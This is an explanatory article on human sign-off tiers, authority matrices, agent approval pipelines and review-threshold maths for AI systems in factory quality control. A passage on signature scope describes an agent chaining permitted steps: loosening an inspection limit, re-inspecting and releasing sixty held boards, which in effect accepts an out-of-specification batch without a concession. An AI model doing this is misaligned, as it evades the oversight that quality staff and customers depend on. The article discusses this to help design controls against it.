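# Tiered human approval and exception handling for AI decisions in manufacturing quality and operations

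## How factories divide decision authority

Tiered human approval means that the type of decision determines who must approve it. In a factory, an artificial intelligence (AI) system may carry out some decisions by itself, while others wait for a named person's approval. Exception handling is the set of rules for cases the tiers don't cover. Manufacturers now need both for AI systems that judge parts, recommend what to do with defective ones, draft quality documents, and propose maintenance, scheduling or purchasing actions.

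Long before AI, aerospace, defence and nuclear manufacturers had to settle who may decide what happens to a part that fails to meet specification. Their rules cover people judging other people's work, and they supply most of the vocabulary for tiered approval.

### The path of a nonconforming part

A part, batch or process has a nonconformity when it fails to meet a stated requirement. If a drawing calls for a bracket with a 10.0 mm hole and a worker drills the hole at 10.2 mm, outside the tolerance, the bracket is nonconforming even if it could still carry its load for thirty years.

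The operator, an inspector, a camera system or the customer may notice the oversized hole. The next step is a hold, which means nobody may use, process or ship the bracket until an authorised person releases it. Placing a hold can take very little authority, since a mistaken one mostly wastes time, but lifting it takes more. The compliance vendor ISMS.online gives two examples of holds, a labelled quarantine area and a status in the plant's software. A hold may also be a locked room. NASA's *MSFC Material Review System* (2020), a set of rules for the Marshall Space Flight Center with an expiry date of June 2025, provided for a secure "crib" for impounded items. Safety staff logged each item in and out and limited entry to review board members and specialists escorted by them.

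Someone must then choose a disposition, the decision on what to do with the nonconforming item. If the hole were too small, a machinist could rework the bracket by drilling the hole to size, and the bracket would then fully meet its drawing. An oversized hole is harder to fix. The machinist might repair the bracket by pressing a sleeve into the hole, which makes it usable even though it still differs from the drawing. An engineer might calculate that the extra 0.2 mm makes no difference under this load and accept the bracket for use as it is. Otherwise the plant scraps the bracket, or returns it if a supplier drilled the hole.

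The US Department of Defense's *Corrective Action and Disposition System for Nonconforming Material* (1986) specified who could decide what to do with a contractor's nonconforming parts. Quality staff appointed by the contractor examined the part first, in a "preliminary review", and could decide some outcomes themselves. The rest went to a board, which sent any proposal to accept a departure from the requirements to the government as the customer.

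| Disposition | Does the item meet its requirements afterwards? | Who decided under the 1986 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap, where the item was obviously unfit | The item leaves production | Quality staff |
| Rework | Yes | Quality staff |
| Return to supplier | The item leaves the plant | Quality staff |
| Repair by a pre-approved standard procedure | No | Quality staff, within the limits of the procedure |
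| Any other repair | No | Board, then government |
| Use as it is | No | Board, then government |

Cases went to a higher authority when an item might go forward while still failing its requirements. Cost did not determine this, since quality staff could order a large casting scrapped even though doing so may lose a great deal of money. Boeing (2017) applies the same rule to suppliers who build to its drawings. They may choose rework or scrap themselves, but must submit any proposal to repair an item or use it as is to Boeing, and may not ship until the board's actions are complete.

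Someone has to check the disposition after it is carried out. A reworked bracket goes back for measurement. A scrapped bracket can get back into stock by mistake, because it looks almost exactly like a good one. The plant then completes the record and closes the case for that bracket. Under the 1986 rules, a separate corrective action board of managers handled the question of why the drill wandered. Even when the decision at preliminary review was easy, the contractor still had to document the nonconformity and deal with its cause.

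### What ISO 9001 requires

Clause 8.7 of ISO 9001, the most widely used quality management standard, covers how companies handle nonconforming outputs. The wording appears in *8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs*, an unofficial copy of the aerospace version (AS9100), which keeps the ISO text and adds to it. A company must identify nonconforming outputs and control them so that nobody uses or delivers them by mistake. It may then correct, segregate, contain or return the output; suspend supply; inform the customer; or obtain authorisation to accept the output under concession. It must verify that any corrected output conforms. The record must describe the nonconformity, the actions taken and any concession, and identify the authority who decided.

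A concession is formal permission to use or ship an item that does not meet its specification. The ISO definition, which the European Union's rail agency (ERA) reproduces in *Concession*, adds that the permission is generally for a limited quantity or period and for a specific use. Without those limits, it would amount to an unannounced change of specification. ERA's *Deviation permit* covers permission given before production, such as when a factory asks to use a different alloy because its usual one is out of stock. A concession is easily confused with a disposition, which is the decision it authorizes, such as using a bracket as it is.

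ISO 9001 does not specify who the deciding authority should be. Clause 8.7 mentions no review board, so a small workshop could satisfy it by having one competent manager sign off. The aerospace additions, by contrast, require the company to define who may review nonconforming items and decide what to do with them, and how it approves those people. Repairing an item or using it as is requires consent from the organisation responsible for the design or its delegate, and also from the customer if the item would depart from the contract. Scrap must be permanently marked or positively controlled until it is physically unusable. The medical-device standard, ISO 13485, also requires a record of the reasons for each decision, according to *8.2.6 Monitoring and measurement of product*, another unofficial copy.

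ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026) announced a new edition of ISO 9001, published on 16 September 2026. The new edition appears to leave these duties unchanged. *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*, a comparison by the consultancy Advisera, lists clause 8.7 under "No change", together with clause 8.6 on the release of products. The table deserves some caution because it places a few other clauses in two categories at once, but 8.7 appears in only one. *ISO 9001:2026* (2026), from the certification body Perry Johnson Registrars, also reports few substantive changes in the final draft. It does note new phrasing that requires records to be "available as evidence", so the wording of the record-keeping duty may differ slightly even if the duty does not.

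Global ACI (2026), the international body that coordinates accreditation, has set a three-year transition during which both editions will be in use. From 31 March 2028, it will allow new certificates only to the 2026 edition. The industry versions have separate schedules. According to TÜV SÜD (2026), a revised automotive standard, IATF 16949, should follow in mid-2027, while ISO 13485 will stay unchanged until April 2030.

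### The material review board

The group that decides what happens to nonconforming parts is traditionally called the material review board. The European space standards body, ECSS (2008), renamed it the nonconformance review board but kept its job the same. Under the Department of Defense's rules, a representative of the contractor's quality organisation chaired the board, which had to include at least one engineer from the group responsible for the product's design. At Marshall, the safety and mission assurance directorate supplied the chair. Engineering supplied four voting members, for materials, stress, mechanical manufacturing and electrical manufacturing, and only the disciplines relevant to the defect had to sign. Members printed and signed their names on the disposition. If they could not agree unanimously, the chair decided.

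A board's authority is also limited. The Department of Defense confined use-as-is to minor nonconformities, which do not affect safety, performance, reliability or similar characteristics, and warned that several minor ones on the same item might add up to a major one. At Marshall, if a defect would still affect a system-level requirement after every remedy, such as the fit with other hardware, it required a formal deviation request outside the board. NASA let board members comment on the proposed remedy while the request was being prepared, but they could not record their comments as a board disposition. This prevented expert advice in the file from being mistaken for approval. An AI recommendation could be mistaken for approval in the same way, because it can look final in the record before anyone has agreed to it.

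Production plays a small role in these decisions. Production staff can usually rework a part and send it back for inspection, but they usually may not release their own nonconforming work, partly because a supervisor who answers for today's output has a stake in accepting it. A US regulation for nuclear plants (10 CFR 50, Appendix B, in the copy at CustomsMobile) therefore requires that quality staff have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The American nuclear quality standard NQA-1, in a comparison document from the contractors' group EFCOG, likewise gives quality staff the organisational freedom to ensure that further processing, delivery or use is controlled until there is a proper disposition. In drug manufacturing, the law assigns a comparable role to a quality unit.

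The other reason, which applies even without time pressure, is that the person at the drill may not know whether 0.2 mm matters. That depends on the load the bracket will carry and on what fits into the hole, which the designer knows. If the contract promises a 10.0 mm hole, the customer also has a say, whatever the designer thinks. The quality department can still be pressured, and a plant can come to treat concessions as routine, but separate authority at least requires someone other than the person under time pressure to sign the decision.

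### Tiered approval and exception handling

Tiered approval sets sign-off requirements for expected classes of decision. A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval that lets a specific decision go ahead. In the first tier, the AI system, or the operator working with it, makes the initial decision or recommendation. In the second tier, a reviewer with separate authority must sign off before that decision takes effect. Some classes need no second tier, just as the 1986 rules let quality staff send a part for rework without calling the board.

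Exception handling governs the cases that the classes do not cover. An exception is a case that the normal rule cannot settle, or one in which someone asks to depart from the rule. A case is part of ordinary tiered work if the plant had settled who would decide it before it turned up, however large or small the decision. A proposal to use a very expensive forging as it is may need five signatures and still be routine, because the plant knew beforehand which five. A cheap bracket with an unreadable serial number can be an exception if no rule covers it. Exceptions often lead to escalation, which means passing the case to someone with more authority or expertise, but escalation also happens in ordinary tiered work.

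In practice, a plant can process some apparent exceptions as tiers. A concession, for example, departs from the specification, but the aerospace rules fix in advance who must approve it. The Department of Defense also let contractors turn a recurring problem into an expected class. A contractor could write a standard repair procedure and, once the board agreed and the government approved it, let quality staff apply it without going back to the board. Each procedure needed an expiry date, a cap on the number of uses, or both, and the government could withdraw it.

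These structures exist to prevent four failures. A wrong recommendation can take effect before anyone able to question it has seen it. Software can put a case that fits none of its classes into the nearest one and decide it automatically. A decision can pass through several departments without anyone being responsible for it. And if the people responsible for output also control release, production pressure can determine quality decisions.

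### What the AI system puts forward

"AI decision" covers several quite different outputs, and a signature does a different job for each.

An inspection verdict passes or fails an item. A false call is a good item that inspection flags as defective, and a slip is a defective item that a check wrongly clears. The slip rate is the share of true defects cleared. People look again at a failed bracket during hold and disposition, but normally nobody looks again at one that passed. Human review of failures alone can therefore catch false calls but none of the slips the machine has already let through.

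In the next step, the system recommends a disposition: scrap, rework, repair, return or use as is. The existing division of authority carries over fairly directly, though this is an inference from rules written for people. Reworking the bracket and measuring it again leaves the requirement unchanged. Using the bracket as is requires a concession, which the software has no authority to grant on behalf of the designer or the customer, however confident it is. A reviewer's decision to act against the recommendation is an override.

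Quality documents include nonconformity reports, investigations and corrective action plans. The person who signs one vouches for its account of what happened and why. Where a standard requires the rationale behind a decision, an AI system can write a fluent one that nobody used to make the decision, and later investigators will rely on it.

Operational actions, such as maintenance orders, schedule changes and purchases, often involve no defective item to lock away, and their effects depend heavily on timing. *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, a trade article in Manufacturing Today, points out that the same order to stop a machine can be harmless while the line is down for a changeover and do great damage when a process cannot be delayed. It argues for a named business owner for each area of decision, even where software does most of the routine work, and against letting software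 decide unfamiliar cases. For example, a system built for common supply shortages should not choose a response when its options conflict with regulations or promises to customers. The article is commentary based on interviews with technology suppliers and reports no measured results. It does identify the harm that waiting for approval can cause, which is easy to overlook when a defective part can be set aside. If every proposal from an overnight run waits for a signature, the morning shift arrives to a long queue, and some of the maintenance and supply problems in it will have got worse.

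## Deciding which actions need whose approval

An authority matrix is a table that lists the decisions a plant expects to face, who may make each one, and who must sign. Many plants already have one for spending. For example, a buyer can commit a few thousand euros, and a director signs for anything larger. The 1986 rules on nonconforming parts amount to another authority matrix. A matrix for AI needs an additional column for what the software may do before anybody signs.

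### Building the matrix

Each row should cover a decision rather than an AI system, because one system may both reorder screws and recommend shipping a cracked casting, and these need different approval rules. People from quality, production, maintenance, purchasing, engineering and IT should write the rows, since each group knows of harms the others would miss. *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* (2026), guidance from the law firm Foley & Lardner, also starts with a cross-functional committee.

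Five criteria help decide how much authority a row needs. One is severity, the worst harm a wrong decision could plausibly do. Average harm is a poor guide because most circuit boards with a doubtful solder joint will work, but one that fails may be used in a hospital.

Reversibility is whether the plant can undo a decision, and until when. A rejected board can go back to the line while it is on hold, but not after it is crushed. It often helps to split a decision at the point where it becomes irreversible, so "reject" becomes one row for holding a board and another for scrapping it.

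Later detection depends on the remaining checks. An electrical test will find a missing connection, but it will probably pass a weak joint that cracks after two years of vibration. The time available is how long the plant can wait for approval before the delay does harm.

Novelty is how much a case differs from the ones people had in mind when they wrote the row. Nobody can rate it in advance because it depends on the individual case. Each row therefore needs conditions under which a case leaves the row and becomes an exception, such as a supplier's first delivery or a defect for which the camera has no category.

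It is safer to let severity and reversibility set the minimum authority for an action than to score all the criteria and multiply. Engineers often multiply scores in failure mode and effects analysis, a method of ranking what could go wrong in which they score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. A failure with scores of 10, 1 and 2 gets 20 points, while one with scores of 4, 5 and 5 gets 100, even though a 10 for severity can mean that somebody dies. The minimum authority can safely be relaxed only where a later check would reliably catch the mistake.

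Lack of time is a bad reason to lower the level of authority required for approval. If the reviewer can't answer fast enough, the plant needs a safe action that the software can take in the meantime. Yamaha Motor's product page *Realizing quality that satisfies Quantity x Quality x Labor-saving* describes such an action for circuit board lines. When the inspection camera finds a defect, the system instantly stops the machine that caused it. The timing of a stop also matters, as Manufacturing Today's point about badly timed stop orders showed. For example, a board that stops inside a soldering oven can overheat.

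Before relying on the matrix, a plant can give fifty old cases to two people who did not write it and have each of them separately choose the row that applies to each case. If they choose different rows for the same case, the wording of those rows needs work.

### Six decisions in one plant

Suppose a plant builds control boards for industrial pumps, and its AI system inspects boards by camera, monitors the machines and drafts orders. Its matrix might look like this.

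| Decision | What the AI system may do alone | Who must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a board | Place it on hold | A quality technician, before scrap |
| Release a flagged board | Recommend release and attach the images | An inspector who does not report to production |
| Change a process setting | Adjust it within a range that engineers have tested, up to a total limit per shift | A process engineer and a quality engineer, for anything beyond that |
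| Postpone maintenance | Propose a new date | The maintenance manager for one postponement, and the plant manager for any more |
| Reorder material | Order an approved part from an approved supplier, within limits on quantity and price | A buyer outside the limits, and engineering and quality for a substitute part |
| Accept an out-of-specification batch | Gather measurements and similar past cases | The design engineer and quality, plus the customer if the batch departs from the contract |

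Rejecting and releasing can involve the same board, the same camera and even the same confidence score, yet they need different authority, just as lifting a hold takes more authority than placing one. A mistaken release may send the board past the last check that could have found the defect. Siemens sells software that re-evaluates the results of optical inspection before they reach an operator, which it promotes as a way to free operators for the true faults. If a plant lets such software clear flagged boards, the software has release authority, even if the plant thinks of it as a labour-saving filter. (How confident it would have to be is a question about thresholds.)

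A process setting affects every board that follows, so a small error can do a lot of damage. Raising the soldering oven by 2 °C may be harmless, but five such changes add up to 10 °C, even though each looked fine to the person or software that considered it alone. The row therefore limits the total change per shift. Retraining the inspection model belongs in the same row because a new model can change the verdict on every later board.

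Maintenance can end up postponed while the request to postpone it is still waiting for approval. If a bearing is due for replacement on Tuesday and nobody answers the request, the machine may run on Wednesday with the old bearing, and nobody will have taken responsibility for the delay. The plant can avoid this by keeping the original date unless someone approves the change. Repeated postponements need approval from someone more senior because wear accumulates even though each request looks the same.

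The limits in the reordering row need to cover cuts as well as increases. Foley gives a hypothetical example in which an agent at a car-parts supplier misreads demand and cuts steel orders. The supplier could face a dispute over its contractual minimum volume, pay for expedited freight to cover the shortage, and owe the carmaker a penalty for late deliveries. An ordinary spending limit would not catch the error, because the agent spent less than usual.

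Accepting the batch needs a concession, so even a much better model would not remove the signatures in the last row.

### Authority at each stage of a task

A single row can combine high automation at one stage of a task with low automation at another. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They argued that designers can choose a different level of automation for each stage.

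A plant can almost completely automate three of the four stages (collecting data, analyzing it and carrying out the decision) while people make the decision. For example, if the protective coating on a batch of 400 pump boards is too thin, software can collect all the thickness readings and compare them with past batches. The design engineer and the quality department then decide what to do with the boards. After they sign, software can update the status of all 400 boards, which is probably safer than having someone type in 400 serial numbers.

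For the decision stage, they used a ten-level scale that went back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The middle of the scale matters most for approvals:

- At level 4, the computer suggests one option.
- At level 5, it carries out that option if a person approves.
- At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
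- At level 7, it acts and then informs the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks, because if the reviewer is at lunch, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

A higher level of automation isn't necessarily better. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed judging a design first by its effects on the people who work with it, including their workload, awareness of the situation, over-reliance on the machine and loss of skill. They then considered reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. Their scale divides authority between a computer and "the human", so a plant still has to decide whether that person is the operator, the engineer or the customer.

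### "Humans decide" and "humans approve"

Foley sorts AI systems into three tiers by autonomy. In Tier 1, "advisory", the AI recommends and humans decide. In Tier 2, "semi-autonomous", the AI recommends and humans approve. In Tier 3, the AI decides and acts without human intervention. These tiers describe systems, so Foley's Tier 2 does not refer to a second-tier reviewer.

In both Tier 1 and Tier 2, the software recommends and a person makes the final decision. Foley does not state how the tiers differ, but the controls it lists suggest a distinction. Tier 1 requires only ordinary model validation and periodic review. Tier 2 also requires testing in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the working environment), approval gates and regular monitoring for drift (a gradual change in the model's performance). A sandbox and a gate make most sense for software that can act, so the two tiers most likely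 match levels 4 and 5 of the older scale and differ in who carries out the action once the person agrees.

Suppose the AI system recommends buying 40 reels of capacitors. Under Tier 1, the buyer opens the purchasing software and enters an order herself, perhaps for 30. Under Tier 2, the system prepares the order and sends it when she clicks "approve". Her formal authority is the same, but under Tier 2 agreeing takes less effort than changing the number. Tier 2 also gives the system access to the purchasing software, so a fault could send an order that nobody approved.

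This difference is real, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much oversight a system gets. If an advisory system wrongly recommends releasing a defective board and an inspector follows the advice, the customer receives the same board as under Tier 2. Foley says the controls should reflect both autonomy and the severity of the consequences, yet its three definitions mention only autonomy. They also don't specify who approves, so a shift supervisor under pressure to ship could be the human approver in Tier 2.

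For high-volume, time-critical work, Foley often prefers "humans on the loop", where agents act while people monitor them and override when necessary. This suits changes a person can notice and undo in time, which excludes scrapping parts. Foley's scheme is legal commentary and offers no evidence from plants that have used it. It does cite a 2026 PwC survey in which only 37% of operations leaders were comfortable letting AI agents carry out whole processes. The others can instead decide which steps of a process an agent may take.

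### From proposal to verification

An AI agent can recommend actions, such as placing an order or dispatching a robot, and can also take them through other software. Each action should go through five steps: proposal, automatic checks, approval, execution and verification. A high-vibration alarm on a conveyor motor is a good example, because the chipmaker NVIDIA has published a design for an agent that handles machine alarms.

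NVIDIA's agent retrieves the machine's history, the site's procedures and similar past cases. It can run a specialist analysis to tell a failing bearing from a faulty sensor. It then drafts a proposal with an observation, a suspected cause, a remedy and a recommended action. The action has to be specific enough to approve, such as "Replace the drive-end bearing on conveyor 3 before Thursday's night shift." "Address the vibration" is too vague because it could mean anything from adding grease to replacing the motor.

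Automatic checks then test the proposal against the plant's rules. They can establish whether the agent has authority over this machine, the bearing is in stock and the action is within the agent's limits. NVIDIA's design flags an action for automatic dispatch if it is within policy and has high confidence, and sends everything else to a technician with the evidence attached. Confidence in the diagnosis doesn't measure the harm a wrong diagnosis would cause, so the policy check has to apply the authority matrix. A check can also be a simulation. TecnoAndroid's *Siemens e NVIDIA, l'AI entra nelle fabbriche* reports that Siemens's electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, runs planning proposals through a digital copy of the whole plant before anyone implements them.

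NVIDIA acknowledges that its alarm agent will occasionally choose the wrong tool or give the right tool bad inputs. The checks need to examine the command the agent will send, because its written summary may correctly name conveyor 3 while the command goes to conveyor 8.

Approvers need more options than yes and no, because a manager who only partly agrees with an action may well approve it if the only alternative is to reject it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six: pause the action, escalate it, narrow it, modify it, defer it or roll it back. The maintenance manager might approve fitting the new bearing only during a changeover, or wait for another vibration reading.

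At execution, the system should repeat any check whose result could have changed, since a mechanic may have removed the motor in the meantime. Tallam's design also lets an action proceed only if every control that applies to it confirms, so a single offline control blocks the action. This is a sensible default for releasing boards, but doing nothing about an overheating machine could be dangerous. The plant has to decide for each action whether it should proceed when a control is offline.

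To verify a repair, someone has to take a new reading on the factory floor, because a closed work order doesn't prove that the vibration has stopped. Kiến Thức's *Schneider Electric bắt tay NVIDIA phát triển AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes agents from Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise that can propose or start a remedy and then check the result. These are the companies' own claims. An agent that took readings from the wrong conveyor before a repair may make the same mistake when it checks the result. The companies also promise that people will keep control of "important" decisions, but each plant has to work out which decisions those are.

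### What a signature covers

A sign-off for an agent should specify the exact action, the items or machines involved, the limits and when the approval expires. Otherwise the agent can do something the signer never considered.

Suppose a buyer approves 40 reels of capacitors from one supplier at up to €300 each. The supplier runs out, and the agent switches to another with the same part number and price. The buyer never assessed the new supplier, but her name is still on the order. Software can prevent this with a hash, a short code that it calculates from the full text of the action. It stores the code when the buyer signs, calculates it again just before execution, and blocks the action if the two codes differ. The signed text can still give the agent some flexibility. For example, if it says "up to 40 reels", the agent may buy 38.

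Approvals need an expiry time because the evidence behind them goes out of date. A manager who decides on Monday to let a bearing run for three more days is relying on Monday's vibration reading. If the agent reuses that approval ten days later, it may be running a bearing that is close to failure. The Department of Defense's limits on standard repair procedures controlled the same risk when people, rather than agents, relied on earlier approvals.

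The signer's own authority sets another limit. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the unexpired permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds. A buyer who can spend €5,000 cannot spend €50,000 by going through an agent, even if the agent's account would allow it. Conventional access controls often check only the most recent caller. This allows the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them. For example, a production planner who is not allowed to release boards could ask an agent with access to the quality records to "clear up the held lots".

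Bundling approvals causes a different problem. If one signature covers thirty releases, the reviewer can't refuse one doubtful board without refusing the other twenty-nine, so the reviewer will often approve all thirty. Some steps should still be approved together, such as removing a bearing and installing its replacement.

Tallam's main argument against checking one request at a time is that it can miss a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent may slightly adjust an inspection limit, re-inspect boards on hold, and release any that now pass. If it loosens the limit, re-inspects and releases sixty boards, it has stayed within its permissions but has in effect accepted an out-of-specification batch without a concession. To prevent this, the software has to check the whole plan before the first step or keep a record of what the agent has already done. For instance, it could stop an agent that has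 changed a limit from releasing any board that failed the old one.

Tallam works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza, and the paper is a design proposal. In a test implementation of the design's core, each decision took a few millionths of a second, so checks like these need not slow a production line. Tallam leaves testing the full system against a live agent benchmark to future work.

### NVIDIA's factory operations blueprint

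In a technical post of 4 November, NVIDIA (2026) describes a larger system, the Factory Operations Blueprint (FOX), a reference design for a "factory manager agent" that coordinates specialised agents and robots. In the post's main example, an optical inspection machine on a circuit board line raises an alert. One agent inspects the board again, another arranges for a robot to take it to rework, and a third investigates the cause and writes a report with its evidence and a recommended corrective action.

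These steps belong in different rows of the matrix. Taking a board to rework is low-stakes if somebody inspects it afterwards. If the repeat inspection finds nothing wrong and the board goes back to the line, an agent has released a flagged part. The corrective action might be a new process setting. NVIDIA also said in its earlier announcement at the Computex trade show that factory manager agents can find gaps in an inspection model's accuracy, generate training data, retrain the model and put it back into production. Changing the model this way gives an agent influence over every later verdict, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as a change to the oven.

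NVIDIA leaves it to the developers who set up the system to "define which decisions require operator review". Two plants could therefore use the same blueprint with very different approval rules, so each needs its own approval matrix, preferably one that quality staff have approved before a developer configures it. "Operator review" may also not count as second-tier approval, because the operator working with the system belongs to the first tier.

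Early users differ in how much they let agents decide on their own. According to NVIDIA, the Taiwanese manufacturer Advantech lets agents manage heating, cooling and lighting in its own factories autonomously, which seems reasonable for actions that do little harm and are easy to reverse. Foxconn's system gives managers answers and action plans. *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatisieren*, published by cash.ch, reports that FOX agents at Erlangen simulate ways to fit in rush orders, but a person makes the final decision on the production plan in dialogue with them. NVIDIA claims cost savings of up to 20% for the Erlangen system, and Advantech projects a 10% cut in energy use. These company figures don't measure how often the agents made the right decision.

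FOX runs on NVIDIA's agent software, NemoClaw, which requires a person's decision for some network requests. *Network Policies*, part of the software's documentation, explains that an agent can reach only the network addresses on an approved list. If it tries to reach another address, the software blocks the request until an operator approves or denies it. This protects the plant's network and data, but doesn't control whether a board is fit to ship.

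The approval screen also shows how an approval can cover more than the approver has considered. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the operator can see the destination, the program that made the request and, where available, the type of request. Approving it keeps that destination open until someone destroys and recreates the agent's sandbox. Another key approves every pending request at once, after a confirmation prompt. This design may be convenient enough for network access during a short session, but in purchasing, approving one order would also allow later orders from the same supplier for as long as the software keeps running.

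### Conditions for a real second tier

A second signature adds little if the second person can't realistically say no. To provide a real check, that person needs a separate reporting line, competence, access to the evidence, enough time and the power to refuse.

Like the nuclear rule, the separate reporting line guards against cost and schedule pressure. A second AI model may be a useful automatic check, but it can't replace the reviewer because it has no authority of its own and nobody can hold it responsible.

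An inspector who is very good at judging solder joints may have no idea whether a thinner coating will survive in a damp pump house. For each decision, the matrix should specify a qualification as well as a job title, and name a deputy with the same qualification to cover nights and holidays.

The reviewer also needs the original images, measurements and machine records. NVIDIA's alarm agent saves the technician time by attaching evidence to the cases it escalates, but the agent selects that evidence. If it missed a repair from last month, the technician will find out only by opening the maintenance history. For difficult cases, the reviewer should be able to examine the board itself.

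A plant can estimate whether its inspectors have enough time to review flagged items. If one inspector receives 240 flagged boards in an eight-hour shift, she has two minutes for each, without breaks. If a proper inspection takes five minutes, she can review only 96. The plant then needs more inspectors, fewer flags or a slower line. She will miss some defects even with enough time, but without it her signature shows little more than that she received the board.

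Finally, a refusal must take effect. The board stays on hold, and nobody can get around the refusal by sending the same request to other reviewers. If someone more senior can overrule the refusal, they should sign under their own name and give a reason. Refusing should also take no more work than approving. If an inspector can approve with one click but must write a page to refuse, they will probably refuse less often, especially at the end of the week.

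## Setting the threshold for human review

An authority matrix lists the decisions software may make alone, but not the confidence required for them. Suppose the inspection system at the pump-board plant estimates the probability that each board is defective. It accepts boards below a lower cut-off, scraps those above an upper cut-off, and sends the rest to an inspector. Both cut-offs depend on what mistakes and reviews cost. They don't apply to decisions that need a signature whatever the probability, such as a concession.

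### Chow's reject option

An early version of this rule comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and "rejections", meaning characters the machine left unread. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rejection rule and its trade-off, in which a machine that rejects more characters misreads fewer. In machine learning this is still called the reject option. "Review" is a better word in a factory, because an inspector may pass a board that the software "rejected" in this sense.

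*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule that compares the probability of the most likely answer with the cost of declining to answer, as a fraction of the cost of an error. If asking a person costs a tenth as much as an error, the machine should decide by itself only when its most likely answer has a probability above 90%.

That rule has one threshold because it assumes all errors cost the same, but shipping a defective board usually costs far more than scrapping a good one. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives a version for errors with unequal costs, which has one threshold for each of the two kinds of error. Each threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of that kind of error.

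### Deriving the two cut-offs

Let *p* be the probability that a board is defective, *L* the cost of a slip, *s* the cost of scrapping a good board, and *r* the cost of a review. For now, we assume the reviewer is always right. As an illustration, we use *L* = $500, *s* = $40 and *r* = $2.

| Action | Expected cost | Cost at *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept automatically | *p* × *L* | $10.00 |
| Scrap automatically | (1 − *p*) × *s* | $39.20 |
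| Send to review | *r* | $2.00 |

Accepting a board is cheaper than reviewing it when *pL* is less than *r*, so the system should accept the board if *p* is below *r/L*, or 0.4%. Scrapping is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − *p*)*s* is less than *r*, so the system should scrap the board if *p* is above 1 − *r/s*, or 95%. Boards with *p* between 0.4% and 95% go to the inspector.

The system therefore has to be 99.6% sure that a board is good before accepting it, but only 95% sure that it is bad before scrapping it. The threshold for acceptance is so strict because accepting one bad board costs as much as 250 reviews.

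Review can also be too expensive to use at all. Without an inspector, the plant would accept boards with a defect probability below *s*/(*L* + *s*), about 7.4%, and scrap the rest. The expected cost is highest for a board exactly at that point, at about $37 whether the system accepts or scraps it. If a review costs more than $37, as a laboratory test might, the two cut-offs cross and no board is worth sending for review.

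### When the reviewer makes mistakes

If the inspector misses 20% of defects but never rejects a good board, a review costs $2 plus the expected cost of a missed defect, which is 0.2 × *p* × $500, or $100 × *p*.

- Review beats acceptance if 2 + 100*p* < 500*p*, so *p* must be above 0.5%.
- Review beats scrapping if 2 + 100*p* < 40(1 − *p*), so *p* must be below about 27%.

The review band has shrunk from 0.4%–95% to about 0.5%–27%, with almost all of the change at the top. At the bottom, the alternative to review is accepting the board, which lets every defect through, so an inspector who catches four in five is still worth using. At the top, the alternative is scrapping the board, which lets no defect through, so the defects an inspector misses count against review.

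Scrapping 100 boards that each have a 50% chance of being defective wastes 50 good boards on average, at a cost of $2,000. A perfect inspector would sort them for $200. An inspector who misses 20% of defects also charges $200, but she would pass ten defective boards on average, which cost another $5,000. Each defective board she passes costs as much as scrapping 12.5 good ones, so she would have to save more than 12.5 good boards for every defect she misses to justify the review.

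If the inspector also scraps 5% of the good boards she sees, the band becomes about 1% to 26%. This mostly affects the lower cut-off, which doubles because nearly all the boards near it are good.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking the fields that software reads from financial documents. It recommends review only if the probability that a field is correct is below 1 − *r_H* − *c/L*, where *r_H* is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of the review and *L* is the cost of an error. If *r_H* is 3% and a review costs 1% as much as an error, the threshold is 96%, so a field that is 97% likely to be correct should skip review. The paper also warns that the reviewer's errors may correlate with the software's. On a circuit board, a defective joint that is hard for the camera to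 classify may also be hard for a tired inspector to spot. The 20% miss rate could then be much higher on the boards that reach her.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, simulated adding a human reviewer to software that was right in 92.7% of cases on its own. When the routing rule ignored reviewer error, a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, whatever they cost, so a plant where slips are the main concern might still benefit from the weaker reviewer, but it would have to check this using its own costs.

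### Whether the probabilities are right

The cut-offs only work if the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match the defect rates the plant observes. Of 5,000 boards rated at 0.4%, about 20 should be defective. If the system rates a board at 0.2% when 1% of similar boards are defective, it accepts the board at an expected cost of $5, although a perfect review would have cost $2.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that, under a simple cost model, expected cost rises as a system's probabilities become more biased in either direction. An overconfident system makes too many decisions alone, and an underconfident one sends people work it could have done. They tested eight language models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated.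 The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off in particular conditions. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, against a true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 percentage points too low on loans to 27 points too high on online comments. A plant should therefore check calibration separately for each product and defect type. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better. For example, solder bridges might need a stricter cut-off than missing parts if the system underrates them.

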